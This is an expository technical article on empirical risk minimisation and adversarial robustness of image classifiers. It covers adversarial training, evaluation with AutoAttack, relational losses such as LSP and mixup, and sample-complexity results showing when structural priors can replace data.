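# Empirical risk minimisation and adversarial robustness: whether structural priors can replace more data

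## Training on average loss and the case against it

Most classifiers are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses, from a class of candidate models, the one with the smallest average loss over the training examples. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly to make it fail. ERM alone produces very little robustness. Adversarial training, the usual remedy, produces much more, but the resulting classifiers still fail on a large share of attacked images. *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* (Wei, Zhou and Wu, 2023) attributes this shortfall to ERM itself and proposes training on the relations between examples as well as on individual examples. Such relations are a structural prior, an assumption about how inputs relate to one another or how the data are shaped, which the designer builds into training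 or into the model. Whether such a prior can replace more data depends first on what we can learn from an average over training examples.

### Risk and its estimate

Let $X$ be an input such as an image, $Y$ its correct label and $f$ a classifier. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, low for a good one and high for a bad one. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Training needs something smoother, usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example,

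$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

and with the 0-1 loss this is simply the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution that the examples come from. What a developer does have is $n$ labelled examples, and the average loss over them is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{\ell(f(X_1),Y_1) + \cdots + \ell(f(X_n),Y_n)}{n}.$$

ERM selects the classifier $\hat f_n$ that makes this average smallest.

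Using the average loss on old examples to predict the loss on new ones requires assuming that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution as future inputs. For a classifier fixed in advance, the $n$ losses are then independent draws of one random quantity, and their average approaches the risk as $n$ grows, which is why test-set scores can estimate the risk. With the 0-1 loss, the standard deviation of the average is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or half a percentage point for 10,000 examples.

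Training scores need a stronger argument, since ERM picks its classifier after looking at the examples and will favour one that happened to do well on them. The stronger argument is uniform convergence. Suppose that, with high probability, empirical risk and true risk differ by at most $\eta$ for every classifier in the class at once, and write $f^*$ for the best classifier in the class. Then

$$R(\hat f_n) \le \hat R_n(\hat f_n) + \eta \le \hat R_n(f^*) + \eta \le R(f^*) + 2\eta.$$

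The middle inequality holds because $\hat f_n$ has the lowest empirical risk, and the outer two follow from the uniform bound. So ERM does nearly as well on fresh data as the best available classifier. The excess risk typically shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times the data. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) notes that this rate is also typical for the adversarial version of the argument.

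### Adversarial examples and robust risk

This reasoning does not cover inputs that someone has chosen to make the classifier fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one under some measure of distance but that the classifier gets wrong. For images, "close" usually means that a person sees no difference. Adversarial examples can also be made with physical objects or sound. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists stickers that fool stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition and inaudible voice commands.

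To study the problem one has to say what the adversary may do. The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the adversary may choose. The most common choice in the literature allows every pixel value to change by at most some $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is usually 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, written 8/255. The robust risk puts the worst allowed perturbation inside the expectation:

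$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big].$$

With the 0-1 loss, the adversarial risk is the probability that a fresh example has at least one allowed perturbation that the classifier gets wrong. It cannot be lower than the ordinary risk, because the adversary can leave the image unchanged.

The two risks can differ greatly. In experiments in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a network trained on CIFAR-10 by ERM correctly classified 94.0% of clean test images but only 0.01% under attack at 8/255.

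### Adversarial training

If ordinary ERM minimises the wrong quantity, the natural correction is to minimise the right one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem over the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, X+\delta, Y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the perturbation set and $L$ the loss. The expectation is as inaccessible as before, so in practice an average over training examples replaces it. Choosing the model with the smallest average worst-case loss is robust ERM. Adversarial training approximates it by alternating between an attack on the current network and an update of the network.

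The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set around a training image and computes how the loss would change with each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any pixel that has left the permitted range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

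Here $\Pi$ is the clipping. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, then updated the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training example. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the worst-case training loss still fell steadily.

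The loss has many local maxima inside the perturbation set, so PGD could in principle miss one much worse than those it finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that an adversary who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. When they trained instead with a single-step attack, which needs less computation, the network overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that the attack produces and had no robustness against PGD.

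Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, while the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. In Robey's later comparison, which used a different network, the corresponding figures for adversarial training were 83.8% and 48.1%. Each pass through the training set took about 288 seconds, compared with 28 for plain ERM.

The statistical justification for ordinary ERM also applies to robust ERM. If the average worst-case loss converges uniformly to the robust risk, the same three inequalities show that robust ERM comes close to the lowest robust risk in its class. Kim and Kwon prove finer results for an idealised learner that may pick any classifier, under regularity conditions on the data and the perturbation cost. As i.i.d. samples accumulate, the best robust classifier for the sample converges to the best one for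 the true distribution, and the fluctuations of the minimised training risk around its mean become approximately normal. That mean is at or below the true optimum because the minimiser fits the chance features of its sample. Kim and Kwon had to smooth the problem first to centre the distribution on the population risk.

### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

Robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier still gets right under attack, depends on which attack is used. A failed attack may mean that no harmful perturbation exists, or only that the attack did not find one. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

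Attacks usually go wrong because of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the signal about which way to move the pixels but leaves harmful perturbations in place. For example, if a defence passes each image through a denoising step with no derivative, PGD has no gradient to follow and fails. But the denoised image is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker can run the step as usual when computing the prediction and treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used this and similar methods on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, and its accuracy under attack held at 47%.

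According to the same study, something is wrong with the evaluation if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. An attack with no limit on its perturbations should always succeed, since it could replace the image altogether.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that masking can be accidental. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large positive constant keeps the highest score highest, so the network's decisions and true robustness stay the same. However, the probability of the predicted class goes to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy goes to 0. In a computer's finite arithmetic the gradient becomes exactly 0, and PGD can no longer update the input. On one published CIFAR-10 model, nearly every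 coordinate of the gradient was zero for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy as its objective;
- the same procedure with an objective in which the scale of the scores cancels out, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
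- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One defence, whose paper had reported 31.4%, kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone but 0% against all four. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

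AutoAttack is still the accepted test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used it to evaluate 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Robust accuracies below are AutoAttack figures unless another attack is named. They are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes a prediction, or that robust risk lies below a stated level.

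### The argument against ERM

Wei, Zhou and Wu's argument relies on embeddings. An embedding is the vector a network uses to represent an input, usually the output of a late layer. They use the layer just before the network turns its scores into probabilities.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If a classifier has a small Lipschitz constant, a small perturbation cannot change its output much. Bahmani remarks that a very large constant is a reason to expect a robust risk well above the ordinary risk.

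The argument itself runs through the introduction, method and conclusion of the 2023 paper, and it comes apart into five premises.

1. **Adversarial training is still ERM.** It replaces each example's loss with a worst-case loss, but the objective remains a sum with one term per example. Wei and colleagues describe this as "treating each example independently" and call their own alternative "non-i.i.d." What that label can mean is the subject of "Three meanings of 'non-i.i.d.'".

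2. **The separate treatment of examples is why robustness needs so much data.** On this view the learner has to infer a complicated distribution of adversarial examples from isolated points. Wei and colleagues cite a theorem that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. They also point to the leading methods of the time, which added millions of outside images, an option that medical imaging, for instance, may not have. Four sections test this premise: "Whether robustness needs more examples", "Whether one minimiser is enough", "Failures that more data does not cure" and "How far more data has taken trained models".

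3. **Relations between examples carry information that such a loss leaves out.** Take two nearly identical photographs of the same cat. A network may give them distant embeddings, and the cross-entropy will charge almost nothing for it as long as both labels come out right with high confidence. Wei and colleagues hold that ERM distorts the map from inputs to embeddings in this way, so that an adversarial example near a natural image can land far from it. "Other methods that use relations between examples" tests how much usable information the relations hold.

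4. **Enforcing those relations in the embedding reduces the need for data.** If neighbours in the input space must remain neighbours in the embedding, each example also constrains the region around it, and "the strong demand for massive training samples could be alleviated". Their regulariser for this purpose, local structure preserving (LSP), is the subject of "Preserving neighbourhoods in the embedding".

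5. **The resulting robustness can be guaranteed.** Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the network's two highest class probabilities at an input $x$, and $L_x$ its Lipschitz constant near $x$. Then no perturbation of size up to $(p_a-p_b)/(2L_x)$ changes the prediction. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a constant of 3, the safe radius is 0.1. Wei and colleagues connect LSP to a bounded $L_x$ in the limit where training examples lie extremely densely around $x$, and they concede that this analysis is ideal and "can hardly be practical". Their paper closes by asking for "deeper theoretical certificates". "What a certificate for such a prior must prove" and "Assumptions about the data that come with theorems" examine what would answer that request.

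## Three meanings of "non-i.i.d."

The training examples for LSP are independent of one another, although a statistician would take Wei and colleagues' label "non-i.i.d." to mean that they are not. The 2023 paper assumes $N$ training pairs "randomly sampled from the joint space" of inputs and labels, which is the usual i.i.d. assumption. The "identically distributed" half holds too. An adversary alters the test images, but robust risk counts that alteration as part of the loss, and the underlying images still come from the training distribution.

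The phrase covers three different things:

- dependent data, where one example carries information about what the next will be;
- a relational loss, which compares examples with one another and so does not split into one term per example;
- a structural prior, such as the assumption that nearby inputs share a label.

LSP's data are i.i.d., but its loss is relational because of a structural prior that neighbours in the input space should stay neighbours in the embedding.

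Other papers use the term as Wei and colleagues do. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009) applies it both to time series, where the examples are dependent, and to ranking, where a loss compares pairs of i.i.d. examples. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (Nong and Ledent, 2025) starts from a pool of i.i.d. labelled images and reuses each image in many training tuples. One reason to call this non-i.i.d. is that two pairs that share an example have correlated losses. But the dependence is between the pairs, not between the examples, and statisticians have known how to deal with it since the 1940s.

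### Averages over pairs

Let $q(z,z')$ be a loss between 0 and 1 for a pair of labelled examples. In ranking, for instance, $q$ is 1 if a rule puts two documents in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The risk is $U=\mathbb{E}\,q(Z,Z')$, where $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, and the natural estimate averages over all pairs in the sample:

$$U_n=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} q(Z_i,Z_j).$$

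Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. With 10,000 examples, it covers almost 50 million distinct pairs. These pairs are not independent observations, because each example appears in 9,999 of them.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, set out the standard way around this, which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding. Cut the sample into two halves and pair the first example of one half with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. This gives $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ pairs with no example in common, so their losses are independent and the ordinary theory applies to their average. Now shuffle the sample and do it again. Write $k$ for $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ and $A_\pi$ for the average loss over the $k$ pairs that the order $\pi$ produces. Averaging over all $n!$ orders uses every pair equally often, so the result is $U_n$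 itself:

$$A_\pi=\frac{q(Z_{\pi(1)},Z_{\pi(k+1)})+\cdots+q(Z_{\pi(k)},Z_{\pi(2k)})}{k},\qquad U_n=\frac{\sum_\pi A_\pi}{n!}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the bound for a single shuffle also holds for the average over shuffles, which gives

$$\Pr\big(|U_n-U|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2\lfloor n/2\rfloor t^2}.$$

For an average over single examples, the exponent has $n$ in place of $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$, which makes the error margin smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at the same confidence level. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound puts the pairwise estimate within 1.9 percentage points of the truth and an ordinary average within 1.4.

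The uniform argument for ERM carries over as well. Let $V$ be the VC dimension of the class of ranking rules, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Clémençon and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule with the lowest pairwise training loss has a risk within

$$4c\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

of the best in the class, where $c$ is a universal constant. That is the familiar $n^{-1/2}$ rate. They call the procedure empirical risk minimisation, without any suggestion that a loss on pairs has left the framework.

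Two later results are closer to how people train networks. Training on every tuple takes too much computation, but Nong and Ledent show that training on a random $M$ of them adds an error of order only $1/\sqrt M$. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2025) proves rates of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, for gradient training on pairs, including the alternating descent and ascent used in adversarial training. These rates require the loss to be convex in the parameters, which it is not for a deep network.

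A second formula of Hoeffding's matters for the dispute over ERM. It splits the estimate into

$$U_n=U+\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(Z_i)+W_n,\qquad h(z)=\mathbb{E}\,q(z,Z)-U.$$

Here $h(z)$ is the average loss when $z$ is paired with a fresh random example, minus the overall mean. The remainder $W_n$ has variance of order $1/n^2$, while the sum has variance of order $1/n$, so in a large sample an average over pairs behaves almost like an average over single examples.

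LSP does not quite fit this theory. Each of its terms involves an example and its nearest neighbours, and which examples are nearest depends on the whole training set. As the set grows, the neighbours get closer, so the quantity being estimated changes with $n$. A penalty on every pair closer than some fixed distance would be a true U-statistic. LSP itself would need a separately proved bound, though the proof could still assume i.i.d. sampling.

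### Sorting the hard cases

| Case | Dependent data | Relational loss | Structural prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames with an ordinary average loss | yes | no | no |
| ERM with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | no | no | no |
| TRADES (each example against its own perturbed copy) | no | no | weak |
| mixup (blends of random pairs) | no | yes | yes |
| A loss on nearest neighbours, such as LSP | no | yes | yes |
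| Nearest-neighbour classifier | no | has no training loss | yes |

**Video frames.** Consecutive frames look alike, so a second frame adds much less information than a second video would. The training objective can stay the same. Ralaivola and colleagues represent the dependence with a graph that has one node per example and a line between any two dependent examples. If the nodes are coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour, the examples of each colour form an independent sample. If the graph needs $\chi$ colours, their generalisation bound for $m$ examples is the i.i.d. bound for $m/\chi$ examples. (Strictly, $\chi$ is a fractional version of the number of colours, which can be a little smaller.) For example, if there are 100 unrelated clips of 300 frames each, and all frames within a clip depend on one another, the graph needs 300 colours and the bound treats the 30,000 frames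 as 100 examples.

Ranking is grouped under the same heading because the same count applies to it. An even number $n$ of i.i.d. examples gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which need $n-1$ colours. Dividing the pairs by the colours gives $n/2$, the number of disjoint pairs in Hoeffding's argument. Dependent data and a relational loss can also occur together, as with a neighbour loss on video frames. *Three rates of convergence or separation via U-statistics in a dependent framework* (2021) studies such combinations.

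**Weight decay** adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the average loss to discourage large weights. The penalty contains no examples, so a developer could write it down before collecting any. It favours some models over others but encodes very little about the shape of the data.

**TRADES.** Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact decomposition. A classifier fails under attack either because it gets the unperturbed input wrong, or because it gets that input right but its decision boundary lies within reach of the adversary. Robust risk is therefore the ordinary risk plus a boundary term. For two classes labelled $\pm1$ and a score $f$ whose sign is the prediction, TRADES replaces both parts with smooth stand-ins:

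$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The function $\phi$ is a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is large when its argument is negative. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises any perturbation that flips the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

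Zhang and colleagues give a small example of why a balance may be necessary. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between stretches of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that gets every unperturbed input right fails on every input under attack, because the attack can always push it across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has the lower robust risk. A similar trade-off appears with photographs. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, TRADES had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training (49.0% against 47.2%) but lower clean accuracy (81.8% against 83.6%).

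TRADES compares two inputs, but the adversary makes the second from the first, so the objective still has one term per example and the loss is not relational. Wei and colleagues agree. Like all adversarial training, TRADES relies on the weak structural prior that the right label does not change within the perturbation set. The part of the loss that compares the two inputs needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also computes it on unlabelled images, which shows that a loss can use unlabelled data without being relational.

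**mixup.** Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train on blends of two randomly chosen examples:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The labels are vectors of class probabilities, so an image blended from 70% cat and 30% dog has a label in the same proportions. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn for each blend from a distribution on $[0,1]$ with a parameter $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the blends turn back into the original examples and mixup becomes ERM. The structural prior is that predictions should change linearly between training examples. The loss is relational because the full objective, apart from the terms that blend an image with itself, is a U-statistic over the training set.

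Mixup works well on clean images, cutting one standard network's CIFAR-10 test error from 5.6% to 4.2%. The original paper also reported better robustness, but this result depends heavily on the attack used. Wei and colleagues tested networks without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at a mild perturbation limit of 2/255. Mixup raised accuracy under PGD from 6.3% to 12.2% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 2.4% to 0.2%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.6% to 6.7%. A relational loss based on a structural prior can evidently make robustness worse.

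**Nearest neighbours.** Mixup pairs examples at random, whereas a neighbour loss such as LSP pairs them by distance, so LSP's prior concerns the local shape of the data. The nearest-neighbour classifier relies on a similar prior but has no training loss. It stores the examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. If no two training inputs coincide, it makes no training errors and therefore minimises the empirical 0-1 risk over all possible classifiers. In a class that large, minimising the empirical risk does not determine the predictions between examples, so the choice of distance has to determine them.

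### Whether a neighbour penalty leaves ERM

There is a good case that LSP does not go beyond ERM. Wei and colleagues write their total loss as an average over training examples of the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the LSP term, which they call a regularisation. Regularised ERM is still ERM in ordinary usage. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), for example, introduce the added penalty in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* as a routine guard against overfitting. On this reading, LSP is ERM with a data-dependent regulariser, and "beyond ERM" describes a difference of degree.

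Mixup, whose full title also promises to go beyond ERM, gives the objection a theorem. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrite its sum over pairs exactly as a sum over single examples:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(\tilde y_i+\varepsilon_i,\ f(\tilde x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

In this formula, $\tilde x_i$ is the original image moved towards the average training image (a quarter of the way when $\alpha=1$), $\tilde y_i$ is the label moved towards the average label by the same fraction, and $\delta_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are zero-mean random noise. So mixup is ERM on shrunken, noisy data. Hu and colleagues have a similar result for a method where an adversary reweights the training examples to make the average loss as large as possible. Each example's weight depends on the other examples, but in binary classification any stationary point of that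 objective is also a stationary point of ordinary ERM with some steeper loss.

An equivalent single-example loss exists in each case, but writing it down requires the other examples or the distribution behind them. Carratino and colleagues' noise $\delta_i$ includes a randomly chosen other training image $x_j$, so replacing example $j$ still changes the term for example $i$. Hoeffding's $h(z)$ is a function of one example, but computing it requires averaging over a random partner drawn from the unknown distribution.

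A simple penalty on neighbours shows what goes missing otherwise. Suppose it charges the squared distance between the embeddings of two nearby inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2=\|f(a)\|^2+\|f(b)\|^2-2f(a)\cdot f(b).$$

The first two terms could belong to a single-example loss, but the last could not, because it cannot be written as a function of $a$ alone plus a function of $b$ alone. It applies only because $a$ and $b$ are close, which depends on the geometry of the inputs and requires no labels. Weight decay has no such term, and neither does TRADES, even on unlabelled images, because its loss is computed on each image separately.

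This reply seems right to me, but it supports only a narrower form of the first premise, that adversarial training ignores the distances between training inputs and LSP uses them. Those distances may not help, because they come from the same images that ERM already had and are only as good as the measure of distance. Results about i.i.d. data also still apply to LSP. If every learner provably needs at least a certain number of i.i.d. examples to become robust on some family of distributions, then so does a learner with a neighbour penalty. A structural prior can get below that number only by ruling out some of the distributions in the family.

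## Whether robustness needs more examples

On some families of distributions, every learner, with or without a neighbour penalty, needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for data made of two Gaussian classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They also described a family on which a suitable prior eliminates the need for extra examples. Both results bear on Wei and colleagues' second premise, that robustness needs so much data because ERM treats each example separately.

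### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose an input is a list of $d$ numbers. Its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know and $g$ is independent standard normal noise in each coordinate. Positive examples scatter around $\theta$ and negative ones around $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and $\sigma$ controls how much the classes overlap. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$.

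With $\sigma$ set to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, Schmidt and colleagues prove three things, each up to constant factors:

- One example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. The learner takes $w = yx$ as its weights and predicts the sign of the inner product $\langle w, x'\rangle$ for a new input $x'$.
- About $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, for $\epsilon$ up to 1/4. The learner averages $yx$ over the examples and uses the average as its weights. (If $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example still suffices.)
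- With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$.

No algorithm, however much computation it uses, can then achieve noticeably better robust accuracy than always giving the same answer. A single example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the gap between the numbers of examples needed for robust and ordinary accuracy grows like $\sqrt d$, ignoring the logarithmic factor, so a hundred times as many coordinates means about ten times as many examples for robustness.

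The error of a linear classifier shows where the cost comes from. To push the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ down, the adversary moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Before the attack the score is normal, with mean $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $w$. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give both error rates in closed form. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, they are

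$$\text{ordinary: }\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust: }\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

After $n$ examples, the averaged weights equal $\theta$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. Most of the noise cancels in $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ because it is positive as often as negative, but none cancels in $\|w\|_1$, which sums the weights' absolute values. The adversary can exploit a weight that is pure noise as easily as one that reflects $\theta$.

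The $\sqrt d$ follows from this. When $n$ is small, a typical weight has size about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack removes about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ from a score whose mean is $d$. The score stays positive on average only if $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. *Kernels, Data & Physics*, lecture notes by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), derives the requirement in the same way, from the product of the weight noise and the perturbation.

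### A worked example

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1, $\sigma = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. With one example, each weight is 1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4.

1. The inner product $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ is the sum of the weights, about 10,000.
2. The mean squared weight is $1+16=17$, so $\|w\|_2\approx\sqrt{170{,}000}\approx 412$ and $\sigma\|w\|_2\approx 1{,}649$.
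3. The ordinary error is $\Phi(-10{,}000/1{,}649)=\Phi(-6.06)$, or about $7\times10^{-10}$.
4. The mean absolute weight is 3.29, so $\|w\|_1\approx 32{,}900$, and the attack lowers the score by half of that, 16,450.
5. The robust error is $\Phi(6{,}450/1{,}649)=\Phi(3.91)$, or about 99.995%.

One classifier misclassifies fewer than one in a billion clean inputs but almost all inputs under attack. About 40% of its weights have the wrong sign, but on clean inputs the other 60% outweigh them.

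With ten examples the noise in each weight falls to $4/\sqrt{10}\approx1.26$. The mean squared weight is 2.6, which makes $\|w\|_2\approx161$ and $\sigma\|w\|_2\approx645$. The mean absolute weight is 1.31, so the attack now removes only 6,550 of the 10,000. The robust error is $\Phi(-3{,}450/645)=\Phi(-5.35)$, about $4\times10^{-8}$. The change between one and ten is abrupt:

| Examples | Sum of absolute weights | Score removed by the attack (out of 10,000) | Robust error |
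|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,900 | 16,450 | 99.995% |
| 2 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 20,100 | 10,050 | about half |
| 5 | 16,400 | 8,200 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 13,100 | 6,550 | 0.000004% |

The classifier with weights $w=\theta$ is robust. The attack reduces its margin by only 5,000, and its robust error is about $10^{-36}$. But a learner cannot estimate these weights well enough from one example.

The general theorems are too loose to be informative at this size. The proof of the upper bound assumes that $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, which is 0.31 here, and the lower bound covers only sample sizes below 0.05. The arithmetic therefore shows only that one method fails, and it takes a different argument to show that every method fails in high enough dimension.

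### Why no algorithm escapes

Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ itself at random, each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and ask what anyone could know about it after $n$ examples. Bayes' rule gives the answer. The best estimate of $\theta$ is the average of $yx$ shrunk towards zero,

$$m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\cdot\frac{y_1x_1+\cdots+y_nx_n}{n}.$$

Given the sample, fresh positive and negative examples are normally distributed with centres $m$ and $-m$ and the same spread. If no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no rule can do better than random guessing.

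The coordinates of $m$ are normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. This largest coordinate stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $n$ is below roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/\log d$. Substituting $\sigma^2\propto\sqrt d$ gives the bound.

The adversary in this proof is rather weak because it ignores the classifier and applies one shift to all the positive examples and the opposite shift to all the negative ones. Schmidt and colleagues relate this to transferability, the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The bound also applies if nobody tampers with individual inputs but the class centres move by up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate between training and use.

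### A prior that removes the cost

In the second model, which Schmidt and colleagues call the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The unknown $\theta$ is a vector of signs, and each coordinate of an example equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise. The model is meant to resemble images of handwritten digits, in which most pixels are almost fully black or white. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example again gives an ordinary error of 1%.

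Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, on the order of $\epsilon^2 d/\log d$. The theorem applies only when $\epsilon$ is below $3\tau$, and therefore at most of order $d^{-1/4}$. At the top of that range, the requirement is about $\sqrt d$ up to the logarithm, as in the Gaussian bound. For larger $\epsilon$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, no matter how much data it gets.

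The remedy is to round each coordinate to $+1$ if it is zero or more and to $-1$ if it is negative, then apply the linear classifier. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so rounding recovers the clean input exactly. The robust error therefore equals the ordinary error, and one example suffices for any $\epsilon<1$.

Let $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.125$, so that each coordinate has the correct sign 62.5% of the time. The classifier $w=yx$, built from a single example, gives a fresh input an average score of about 625, with a standard deviation near 97, so it almost never errs. An attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ lowers the score by $0.1\times10{,}000=1{,}000$, so the same classifier almost always errs. With the rounding step added, it again almost never errs, even at $\epsilon=0.9$.

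This is a proved case of a prior replacing data. The designer has to know that each coordinate of a clean input takes one of only two values, and that the gap between those values is more than twice what the adversary can change. This knowledge gives no information about $\theta$, which still has to be learned from the example. It also involves no relation between examples, since rounding acts on each input separately. The designer can build it into the model and then train by ordinary ERM.

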